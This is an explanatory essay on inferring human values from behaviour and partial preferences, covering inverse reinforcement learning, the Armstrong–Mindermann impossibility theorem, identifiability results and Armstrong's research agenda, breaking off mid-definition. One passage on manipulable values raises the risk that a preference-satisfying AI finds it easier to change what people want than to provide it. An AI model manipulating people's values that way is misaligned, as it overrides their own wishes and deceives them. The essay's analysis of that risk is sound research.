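# Inferring Human Values from Partial Preferences: Theory, Toy Models and Evidence

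## The problem of working out what a person values

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what a person cares about from evidence such as their choices and answers to questions, and then act on the result. It borrows from machine learning and from economics, where researchers have long inferred preferences from purchases. AI safety researchers took an interest because writing down human values by hand looks hopeless, because even a small error in a written goal can lead a capable machine to bad results. Learning the goal from people is also difficult, since people show only fragments of what they value. These fragments often conflict, and they don't cover most of the situations a person could face. In one detailed proposal, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested finding the fragments in the person's own mental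 models and combining them into one consistent account.

The International Food Information Council (IFIC, 2025) found that 75% of Americans said they were trying to limit or avoid sugars. A shopper who says this might still buy a packet of biscuits most weeks. She may also never have considered most of the other foods in the shop, so if someone asked her whether date syrup counts as the kind of sugar she means to avoid, she would have to decide on the spot.

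A preference that an observer infers from her behaviour, such as this purchase, is a *revealed preference*, and one she reports when asked is a *stated preference*. Her values are harder to pin down, but they are roughly whatever a helper with her interests at heart should serve when filling her basket. Neither the biscuits nor the resolution is obviously a good guide to those values, and she may not yet have any preference about date syrup.

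### Basic terms

Economists and AI researchers usually write down what an agent wants as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the shopper had one, it would rank biscuits against fruit, date syrup against honey, and an extra year of life against a decade of puddings. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes and its ranking can't run in a circle, but real preferences need not meet either condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives everyday examples of both failures. Someone choosing among five objects doesn't need to rank the other four once she knows her favourite, and may never do so. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents to swap A for C, ten more to swap C for B, and ten more to get A back. So anyone who writes down a utility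 function for a real person is filling in missing rankings and removing circular ones as well as describing her preferences.

A *reward function* scores single steps of behaviour in the same way, such as reaching for the packet or walking past it. A *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in every situation. The *planner* is whatever turns the agent's goals into behaviour, including all its skill, errors and biases. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats the planner as a function p that maps a reward function R to a policy π, so that p(R) = π.

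*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards along that equation, inferring the reward function an agent is pursuing from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. A machine could copy the shopper's policy without inferring her reward function, but it would then buy the biscuits most weeks, as she does. Learning the reward function is better when the machine has to outperform people or work somewhere new.

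An observer sees π and wants to infer R, but doesn't know p either. The shopper may care mostly about taste and plan well, or she may care mostly about health and lose her resolve at the shelf. Both explanations fit all her purchases, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of further observation can distinguish between such explanations without an assumption about how rational she is.

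### How choices and statements mislead

People's choices reflect both what they want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five circumstances in which choices are a poor guide to a person's actual interests: the choice is passive, the problem is complex, the person has little experience of it, somebody is marketing to them, or costs and benefits arrive at different times. The paper's figures on passive choice come from retirement savings plans at four American companies. When employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after hire. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were enrolled. The default is unlikely to have changed what the workers wanted for their old age.

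Timing can change which preference the shopper reveals about the biscuits, as in this calculation, adapted from an investment example by Beshears and colleagues. Suppose that resisting the packet means losing 4 units of pleasure immediately and gaining 6 units of health later, and that she counts anything that isn't immediate at half its size. When she plans next week's shop, she compares a gain of ½ × 6 = 3 with a loss of ½ × 4 = 2 and resolves to resist. At the shelf, the loss is immediate and counts in full, so she compares 3 with 4 and buys. She would reveal a preference for resisting if she could bind herself in advance, but because she can't, she reveals the opposite one. The two choices alone don't establish which preference is the real one.

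Statements are unreliable for different reasons. They are easy to make, people shade them to look good, and people sincerely announce plans that they don't carry out. At one company in the same paper, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Such statements can still reflect a real wish, as seems true of the 70% of American smokers who said they wanted to quit, many of whom had tried and failed within the year. Beshears and colleagues conclude that self-reports deserve some weight but shouldn't be taken at face value. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give them in a particular case.

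In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong said that a person's choices and statements can both be wrong, whereas what she prefers at a given moment is whatever she models in her head as the better option. He therefore proposed collecting *partial preferences*, which are preferences within a person's mental model that compare situations that differ in one respect, with the rest held fixed. His example is someone going to the cinema who would rather bring a friend than go alone, a thought that involves almost nothing else in the universe.

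### Four troubles with human values

Even if a machine could read a person's thoughts directly, the values it found there would be messy. *Defining the ways human values are messy* (Armstrong, 2018) describes human values as changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined.

They are *changeable* because they shift with social pressure, new roles in life and new information, including fiction, and Armstrong suspects that people mostly don't notice the shift. They are *manipulable* because a capable person, or potentially an advanced AI, can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push them in a chosen direction. This matters for value learning because, if a machine's task is to satisfy the shopper's preferences and those preferences depend partly on what the machine shows her, changing what she wants may be easier than providing it.

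Values are *contradictory* when someone holds firm opinions that conflict, such as enjoying food and wanting to be thin. They are *underdefined* when someone has no strong opinion and their answer depends on how they are asked. Armstrong's earlier post, *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, describes a 1950 survey of Americans. When asked first about communist journalists, 36% agreed that they could report freely from the United States, and 66% then agreed to the same freedom for American journalists in the Soviet Union. When the order was reversed, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answers were the "real" ones, because most respondents were loosely attached to both press freedom and their country, and the first question determined which attachment they drew on. He draws no sharp line between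 underdefined and contradictory values, since the first become the second as loose attachments strengthen.

A commenter on the 2018 post disputed that these are defects, arguing that a "contradictory" taste for food and thinness is just two simpler preferences in balance, and that "changeable" values merely depend on context. Armstrong answered that the values themselves can change, through experience or social pressure. The commenter saw nothing messy in learning from experience, because someone who puts on weight, falls ill and then cares more about her diet is doing what a perfect reasoner would do. That is fair in some cases. A shopper who gives up sugar after a diagnosis may have learnt something about her body without changing her values. But a machine watching her would have to work out whether she had learnt something or her values had changed, and her behaviour can look the same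 either way.

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that three of the problems are relatively easy to deal with and that underdefinition is the hard one. He gives the example of an elected leader who starts to behave like an autocrat. Citizens believe in resisting tyranny and in putting up with democratic politics until the next election, but this case has features of both. They have no preference about it yet, and the one they form may depend on which features they hear about first. A powerful AI could produce much stranger cases. He imagines people bred to want very strongly to be slaves. The usual objection that slavery rests on coercion would not apply to them.

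The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of missing preference. In the first, reflection or more information would fill the gap in exactly one way. Date syrup may be an example, if reading the label is enough to settle the preference. In the second, the gap could be filled in several ways, and nothing determines which will result. In the third, the person can't compare the options at all, as with the destruction of the pyramids of Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A machine can help by supplying the information on the label. But when several ways of filling a gap would be equally faithful to the person, somebody has to choose one, and Armstrong concedes in an earlier post that making human values fully rigorous "is not value-free".

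### From revealed preference to Armstrong's agenda

Economists met this problem first. In the late nineteenth century, their theory of consumer choice rested on utility, meaning felt pleasure, which nobody could measure accurately. Vilfredo Pareto argued that they should use rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of the theory, Hands describes the core idea as a kind of consistency: if someone chooses A when B is available, she will choose B only when A is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's approach. Even so, seventy years after his proposal, Beshears and colleagues wrote that economists in practice nearly always treat revealed preferences as people's true interests.

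Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for machines in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They asked how to extract a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that makes no mistakes. Even under that assumption, a large set of reward functions fits the behaviour. A function that scores everything zero fits any behaviour, since no action could then count as a mistake. They proposed preferring reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods allowed for mistakes by assuming that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of an option's value. This assumption accounts for random mistakes but handles recurring ones badly. If someone who is trying to give up biscuits eats them most weeks, these methods will tend to interpret the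 lapses as a liking for biscuits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to the whole approach inherited from economics, including the assumption that preferences adequately represent values.

How much this matters depends on how much the machine has to learn. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished narrow from ambitious value learning in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. *Narrow* value learning means learning what someone is trying to do in a particular task, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. *Ambitious* value learning means learning everything she wants over the very long term, well enough that the machine could keep acting on it if she died tomorrow. A narrow learner could choose food with less sugar for the shopper and ask her about the date syrup. An ambitious one would need to know how she trades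 pleasure against years of life, and what she would think of foods and bodies that don't exist yet.

Christiano finds the narrow project much more tractable, but he isn't sure it is enough, because a sufficiently clever machine will come up with plans no human would have thought of, and someone has to judge whether those plans are good. He also thinks safety researchers dismissed the narrow project too quickly. A machine might learn quite reliably that people want to stay in control of their AI systems and to understand their own wishes better. It could then use its full abilities to pursue those aims, and keep asking questions as circumstances changed, without ever settling the hard cases itself.

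Armstrong's June 2019 research agenda is ambitious in this sense. It aims to identify a person's partial preferences and then combine them into one utility function. His condensed version, *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, starts from the claim that a machine needs a human theory of mind, which is people's instinctive grasp of what others want. People can't easily spell this out, so he expected engineers would have to build it in deliberately. A reader objected that people can't spell out how they recognise cats either, yet general learning methods recognise them better than hand-built methods do. Armstrong granted that general methods might also learn theory of mind, given the right data, but said this would not solve the problem of underdefined values.

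He gave the agenda a better than 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. These are guesses about his own plan, and he hedged them by writing that he saw no large conceptual holes, but that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped to make major progress on AI in a summer, could have claimed the same. By the time of another interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he was working on how to extend concepts and goals to situations unlike the ones they came from, which he called "the very center" of alignment.

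### What kinds of evidence bear on it

Asking whether a machine can recover what a person cares about raises several questions, which need different kinds of evidence. A proof can establish that no amount of a certain kind of data is enough, but not how often the worst case occurs in practice. A *toy model*, a deliberately simple invented case in which every part can be inspected, can show whether a procedure like Armstrong's runs at all and what it does when preferences conflict. It can't show that people have preferences of that form, because the model's author chose them.

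Simulated people are also useful because the experimenter wrote their goals and can check an algorithm's answer against them, which is impossible with living people. Experiments with trained networks bear on underdefinition because they test whether a system that learnt a concept from familiar cases applies it sensibly to strange ones. Studies of real people test whether someone gives the same answer twice and whether her answers are consistent with each other. Only deployed systems, such as recommenders that learn from clicks, show what happens when a machine infers the preferences of millions of people while influencing what they choose next.

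## Proofs about what behaviour alone can reveal

A reward function is *identifiable* if enough of the available kind of data would determine it. Most theorems about identifiability make the generous assumption that the observer has watched a person for so long that it knows her whole policy and can predict everything she does. The remaining question is how many different reward functions could have produced that policy.

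### Ambiguity when the person is rational

Many different reward functions fit the behaviour of even a shopper who never makes a mistake. Doubling all her rewards wouldn't change what she does, and neither would adding 5 to each of them. Armstrong and Mindermann regard such changes as harmless because they don't affect her ranking of the options.

*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is less innocent. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s that the person can be in, and change her reward for taking action a in state s to

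R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)].

Here s′ is the state she reaches next, E takes the average over the possible next states, and γ is her discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. The new function adds the potential of the state she leaves to her reward and subtracts the discounted potential of the state she enters. Her next move adds that potential back, so over time all the potentials cancel except that of her starting state, which she can't change.

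Suppose the shopper can only be at home or in the shop, and γ is ½. The two sets of rewards below differ by shaping, with a potential of 0 at home and 4 in the shop.

| | Stay at home | Walk to the shop | Linger in the shop | Walk home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the walk out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes the shop | 0 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose one shopper enjoys the walk to the shop and cares about nothing else. Another dislikes that walk, likes being in the shop and likes walking home even more. Both will walk back and forth forever. Counting future rewards, going to the shop is worth ⅔ more than staying at home for each of them, and going home is worth ⅓ more than staying in the shop. If they chose with Boltzmann-rational noise, they would therefore make the same mistakes equally often.

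Suppose roadworks close the route, so anyone who sets out ends up back at home. The shopper who likes the walk keeps setting out, and the one who likes the shop stays in. An observer can therefore sometimes remove this ambiguity by watching the same person in a different environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and AI researchers infer preferences, cites a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to fix the reward up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. That proof applies to people whose choices are partly random. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result for someone who always takes the best action, but it requires watching her across a whole class of environments that covers every way actions could lead to outcomes, and it still leaves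 the harmless ambiguities of scale.

### Any reward fits any policy

The roadworks only help an observer who knows that the shopper is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They required only that a planner p and a reward function R satisfy p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. To prove it, choose the planner that outputs π for every reward function.

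Observing her in more environments doesn't help here, because π already specifies what she would do in every situation, including if the road were closed. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour, and a planner can account for them as easily as for her purchases.

More than one reward function can fit even a very simple policy. The shopper leaves biscuits off her list, then buys them when she reaches the shelf. Each line of the table gives a reward function that fits this policy, given the right planner.

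| Planner | Leave biscuits off the list | Put them on the list | Walk past the shelf | Buy them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Weak-willed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak-willed, reversed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call three pairs of planner and reward degenerate. The first combines an indifferent planner, which outputs her policy regardless of the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere, so she wants nothing. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does. This makes her perfectly rational and treats even her mistakes as things she wanted. The third uses an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so she always does what she least wants.

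A friend would more likely say that the shopper wants to go without biscuits, plans accordingly, then gives in and buys them. This is a crude version of the weak-willed account. Reversing both its planner and its reward gives a shopper who wants biscuits, leaves them off her list by mistake and corrects the mistake in the shop. That could be true of someone who diets only because other people expect it. Applied to a whole life, though, the same reversal gives a person who wants to be ill and poor and to see her children miserable, but is too incompetent to bring any of this about.

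### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Results of this kind, known as No Free Lunch theorems, usually lose their force once a learner prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that this preference doesn't rule out reading the shopper as an incompetent seeker of misery, even though that reading seems needlessly elaborate. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

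The argument starts from any account that fits the shopper's behaviour, sensible or not. Running the account's planner on its reward produces her policy. The instruction to do that is short, so no account that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Her policy here is a two-line program: if writing the list, leave biscuits off; if at the shelf, buy them.

Each degenerate pair can be built by adding to those two lines. The indifferent pair adds an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero. The greedy pair adds a reward of 1 for following the two lines and 0 for anything else, and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with a couple of minus signs. All three are therefore barely longer than the policy, and no pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than the policy.

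The sensible account also has a rival that reverses the person's values but predicts the same behaviour. Any program that describes the sensible account can be made to describe the rival with a small addition, which flips the sign of the reward and has the planner flip it back before using it. The two accounts are therefore about equally simple, and a learner that judges only by simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

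Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs stay near the minimum even if the measure counts running time as well as program length. The greedy pair is short but slow, because it runs the whole policy again for every action it considers. They therefore sketch a planner that detects when a reward merely encodes a policy, and runs that policy only once.

Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, also fails, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but still admit hybrids, such as a shopper who is indifferent when she writes her list and greedy at the shelf. The authors add that most such proposals seem to come from a wish to escape the theorem rather than from a principled view of planners and rewards.

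Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accurately describe the result more narrowly, as one about learners biased towards explanations in which planner and reward are jointly simple. Real learning systems have other biases, partly because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A different bias might favour the sensible account, but any reason to think that it did would have to come from outside the behaviour.

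### What is proved and what is conjectured

Any reward fits any policy unconditionally, but the simplicity theorems hold only for programming languages in which the operations above are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if building a degenerate or reversed pair from any other pair never adds more than c to the length of the program. A contrived language could use the single character 0 for the sensible account and require a million characters for every rival. Changing languages alters all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. In ordinary languages the operations are short. Picking the highest score, for example, takes a loop and a comparison.

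The claim that the sensible account is *more* complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a sensible account must describe human error in great detail. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each participant and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

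It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, the answers varied, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple recipe, which they count as evidence but not proof.

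Whether the conjecture is true makes little practical difference. If it is true, a learner that prefers simplicity will favour the degenerate accounts. If it is false, the sensible account is only about as simple as the degenerate ones and its own reverse, so the learner still has no basis for acting on someone's behalf.

### The cost of not knowing, and the need for normative assumptions

How badly could a machine serve someone in this position? Adapting a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann give an answer in terms of *regret*, which is how much worse an agent does, by a given reward function, than it could have done. Whatever policy π the machine follows,

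max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In words, there is always some reward function under which the machine's regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the machine must either buy the biscuits or leave them. Its regret is greatest, at 2, when it picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it tosses a coin in that case, it scores 0 on average, so its average regret can't exceed 1. No other strategy has a better guarantee. So without assumptions about the shopper's planner, even a machine that could predict everything she will ever do could guarantee her no better result than a coin toss would.

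It lacks a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a preference or as rational, which observation alone cannot supply. One example is "People mostly don't act against their own interests". Another is "Choices made in advance are a better guide to what someone wants than choices made at the shelf", which would settle the case of the biscuits. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that statements about what is don't imply any statement about what ought to be. They still suggest that a few minimal assumptions might let a machine infer the rest from data. Armstrong's own proposal involves looking at the processes inside a person's head as well as at what she does.

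Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, even though people infer each other's wants every day. A friend who sees the shopper sigh and put the packet in her basket has a fair idea of what is going on, and most other people would agree with him. If people reach similar conclusions about each other's wants, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation.

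This reply seems right. People learn a lot about motives from being told about them, but they already need assumptions about the speaker to make sense of what they hear. The reply doesn't establish, however, that the shared assumptions are correct, and disagreements between cultures suggest that some of them are local. The objection is still encouraging for value learning. If a machine only has to reach the conclusions that people would reach about each other, its designers need to find the assumptions people already use, which is a more modest job than discovering what rationality is.

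### What economists assume

Since the 1980s, economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices to predict behaviour in conditions nobody has yet observed. They call this dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish drivers' behaviour under that tax to estimate their preferences, then predicted from those estimates what would happen if the government cut the tax.

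In these models a person maximises her reward plus a private random shock to the appeal of each option, whereas in the version of inverse reinforcement learning that AI researchers now use most, she maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that with standard settings the two models yield identical behaviour, so no record of choices could tell them apart. If a shopper buys a packet of biscuits she hadn't planned to buy, an economist would attribute the purchase to a passing craving, which is part of what she wants, while under the other model she bought it because she likes some variety. An older method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, treats similar deviations from maximising reward as mistakes. Whether a helper should respect the purchase or prevent it depends on which explanation is true, so methods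 in everyday use already differ on the question that Armstrong and Mindermann raised in theory.

The shaping problem also arises in both fields. Kang proves that shaping never changes the policy of this kind of noisy chooser. He credits Magnac and Thesmar, and Cao and colleagues, with the converse, that two reward functions produce the same policy only if they differ by some potential. Shaping is therefore the only ambiguity left. Economists deal with it by assuming they know the reward for one *anchor action* in every state. In Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor was replacement, and the model included the price of a new engine.

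The ratio of two actions' frequencies gives the difference in their values, including future rewards. The anchor turns these differences into absolute values, and subtracting the future rewards leaves the immediate reward. An economist who used this procedure and assumed that staying put is worth nothing, at home or in the shop, would conclude that our shopper likes the walk out.

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", meaning that it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and the two-place example supports them. If the shopper likes lingering in the shop, the anchor is false, yet the model will still fit every walk she takes. It will go wrong only if the road closes, when it will predict that she keeps setting out. This is a serious problem, because economists estimate preferences largely to predict the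 effects of changes like this one. Some predictions, though, are the same whichever of the equivalent rewards is true.

Restricting the form of the reward can also remove the ambiguity. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to learn the reward and the potential separately. They tested it on a simulated four-legged ant, disabling two of its legs after training. An ant trained by a related imitation method failed completely, while one using the learned reward found a new way to crawl. But Kang shows that the method's guarantee holds only when rewards depend on the state alone, the outcomes of actions involve no chance, the environment is sufficiently connected and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return. The first fails for a shopper who enjoys the walk itself rather than being in any particular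 place.

### When the assumed model is wrong

All these methods assume a planner, and the assumption is always somewhat false. Skalse and Abate asked how false it can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They studied the three standard models, in which a person always acts optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or gets the bonus for varied behaviour.

If the model is exactly right and the machine acts in the same environment it learned in, the remaining ambiguity does no harm. The machine can recover how a Boltzmann-rational person ranks every policy. If the person is perfectly optimal, it can recover only which policies are best, because she never takes a second-best option and so gives no sign of how she ranks the rest.

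The tolerance for error is smaller. By Skalse and Abate's criteria, a learner that assumes perfect optimality has no tolerance for error. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still recover a person's full ranking if it is wrong about how noisy she is, but not if it is wrong about anything else. If the aim is only to find her best policies, her mistakes can follow any pattern as long as she takes the best action more often than any other. A person who wants to give up biscuits meets this condition if she gives in occasionally, but not if she buys them most weeks.

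Errors about how people discount the future or about what actions lead to can be worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about what actions lead to, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. Slightly wrong discount factors can also lead to very large errors. This matters because most methods assume a constant discount rate, but a large body of research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

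A tiny error can do so much damage because large gains and losses can cancel out without affecting behaviour. Suppose that it rains on half of the shopper's walks. An observer can't rule out that she gains an extra 1,000 units from every dry walk and loses 1,000 on every wet one, because the two cancel on average and her behaviour would be the same. But if the true chance of a dry walk is 51%, they no longer cancel, and each walk is worth an average of 20 units more than before. The hidden amounts could equally be a million, so there is no limit to how much a small error can matter.

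The example is also somewhat reassuring, since nobody thinks shoppers have preferences like that. These theorems concern the worst reward function that fits the evidence, and they don't establish how often anything like it occurs. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about another of their results, which shows that a small error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the reward. The proof relies on people being almost indifferent between everything, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models of behaviour did cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

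Inverse reinforcement learning can also be useful without a guarantee. Rawat and Rust report that researchers applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. That task is narrow, since the system recommends routes on much the same roads where it observed the drivers. The theorems are more worrying for a machine that must act on someone's values after the world has changed.

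### A person who is still learning

The work so far treats the person's policy as fixed, but people often have to find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries films from various genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers. A recommender that assumes her early choices reflect her preferences will get them wrong. The paper asks what a predictor can infer if it sees only her choices, not how much she enjoyed them.

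They first assume that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then track her best option by assuming that it is whatever she chose last time. In the simplest setting, where every choice is among the same options, this rule's total regret exceeds hers by at most 1.

The predictor cannot recover her reward function, though. If she always watches a thriller, thrillers may be worth 1 to her and everything else nothing, or she may like all genres equally. She has no regret in either case, and her choices are the same, so any guess about her rewards will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one case. The total error in that case grows in proportion to time.

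The outlook improves if she converges to Boltzmann-rational choice, because then her lesser choices carry information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the predictor count how often she picks each option and work backwards. With two options, the formula is

R(thriller) − R(comedy) = (1/β) × ln(share of thrillers ÷ share of comedies),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 1 and she chooses thrillers 73% of the time, thrillers are worth about 1 unit more to her than comedies. Her early, ill-informed choices distort the count, but they make up a shrinking share of it. If she learns fast enough, the predictor's average error also falls towards zero, although the guarantee is weaker when she hardly ever picks some of the options.

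When her choices also affect which situation she will be in next, the predictor approaches only the relative value of each action, including all its future consequences. This isn't enough to determine the reward. The shopper who likes the walk out and the one who likes the shop have the same relative values, so even a perfect predictor of this kind couldn't tell them apart.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality is an awkward model of a person with limited abilities, since she would need to know the exact value of every option to make mistakes at the right rate. The model also assumes that β isn't negative. Someone who prefers comedies by 1 unit, but picks the option she likes less as often as other people pick the one they like more, would also choose thrillers 73% of the time. Nothing in her viewing history rules this out. The predictor gets the right answer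 because of the reasonable assumption that people tend to choose what they like.

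## Locating partial preferences in a person's mental models

The impossibility theorem concerns an observer who knows everything a person would do but nothing about how she comes to do it. Armstrong avoids it by defining preferences by what goes on in her head rather than by her behaviour.

### Two programs that make the same call

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the idea with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings. The five cards she shares with Bob include a third king and two tens, so she has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and let him have the pot.

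Alice calls in a hand of poker. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, relying on her reading of his manner. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. The appendix gives a short program for each version of Alice.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| She estimates her chance of winning from | the cards | Bob's behaviour |
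| She calls if the chance is | above 50% | below 50% |
| Her estimate in this hand | high | low |
| Her move | call | call |

Someone who saw only the call couldn't tell which Alice was playing, but someone who read the program could.

An observer could also keep watching to see how Alice responds when Bob flirts with her or what she does after glimpsing his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that this would work in practice, because the observer already makes ordinary assumptions about people. Without those assumptions, no amount of watching would show what Alice wants, though reading her program might.

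Reading the program helps only if its labels mean what they seem to mean. Suppose the function that reads Bob's behaviour actually returns *his* chance of winning. The second Alice then calls when Bob is likely to lose, so she wants the money too. Brains have no labels, so Armstrong has to define which internal states count as preferences and find out what those states are about.

### What counts as a partial preference

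People often build small mental models of situations, real or imagined, and label some of the actions or outcomes in them as better or worse. Armstrong calls such a model, together with its labels, a partial preference. His earlier names for it include "model fragments", used in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, and then "proto-preferences".

His examples include "I wish I was rich", "this is much worse if there are witnesses around" and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of being mugged. Like the wish for company at the cinema, each involves a single difference. The shopper has a partial preference when she picks up a yoghurt and wishes it had less sugar. She isn't thinking about its price or her pension at that moment.

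Each partial preference also has a *weight*, its strength relative to the person's other partial preferences. Armstrong needs only relative strengths because he uses weights to trade preferences off against each other.

Some of these models may be subconscious. Armstrong suggests treating certain gut reactions as partial preferences, such as the fear of touching a fire, which most people are glad to have. Fear of flying is trickier because many who have it would rather not. Amusement park rides are trickier still, since riders want the ride to feel less than perfectly safe but don't want to be paralysed by fear. Armstrong counts people's opinions of their own reflexes as values, but not the reflexes themselves.

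### From two options to an ordering

Armstrong's first formal definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, divides a description of the world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which she isn't. Call a setting of the foreground y and a setting of the background z. A partial preference consists of two foreground settings, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that

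(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z), for every z in the set Z.

Someone deciding whether to walk or run home may be thinking about how tired she is and how she would look running. She isn't thinking about the GDP of Sweden or the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft, so these belong to the background. They don't affect her choice as long as they stay within a normal range, but she would run if Voyager 2 were about to land on her. The set Z therefore contains only backgrounds that she would regard as normal. Her sense of what is normal is vague and often mistaken, but this rarely affects her preference. For example, she could misjudge the number of malaria deaths by a factor of a thousand and still know whether she wants to run.

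Armstrong suspected that his idea was not new and asked readers for earlier work. One suggested the philosophical literature on *ceteris paribus* laws, which hold when other things are equal. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave a more similar account in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). For von Wright, preferring p to q means preferring a situation with p but not q to one with q but not p, when the two are otherwise alike. This has almost the same form as Armstrong's definition. But von Wright was studying the logic of preference in general, whereas Armstrong wants to identify particular thoughts, which include only a limited idea of what else could vary.

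Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed a similar tool in computer science, the *CP-net* (conditional preference network). It is a diagram of how someone's preference about one feature depends on other features, such as preferring white wine with fish and red with meat. A standard CP-net starts from a fixed list of features and ranks the options for each one, given the features it depends on, but it doesn't record how strong the preferences are. A person's partial preferences have strengths, don't share a common list of features, and aren't already organized into a single diagram.

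The first definition soon ran into trouble with the thought "the more people smile, the better the world is". It compares only two settings, so it can't express that three smiles are better than two and two better than one. In *Toy model piece #1*, from July 2019, Armstrong replaced it with a *preorder*. This is an ordering, written ≤, that meets two conditions. Every world is at least as good as itself, and if w₁ ≤ w₂ and w₂ ≤ w₃, then w₁ ≤ w₃. Unlike a utility function, a preorder can leave pairs of worlds uncompared. Let w(n, v) be a world in which n people are smiling and v describes everything else. The thought about smiles then becomes

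w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) exactly when v = v′ and n ≤ m.

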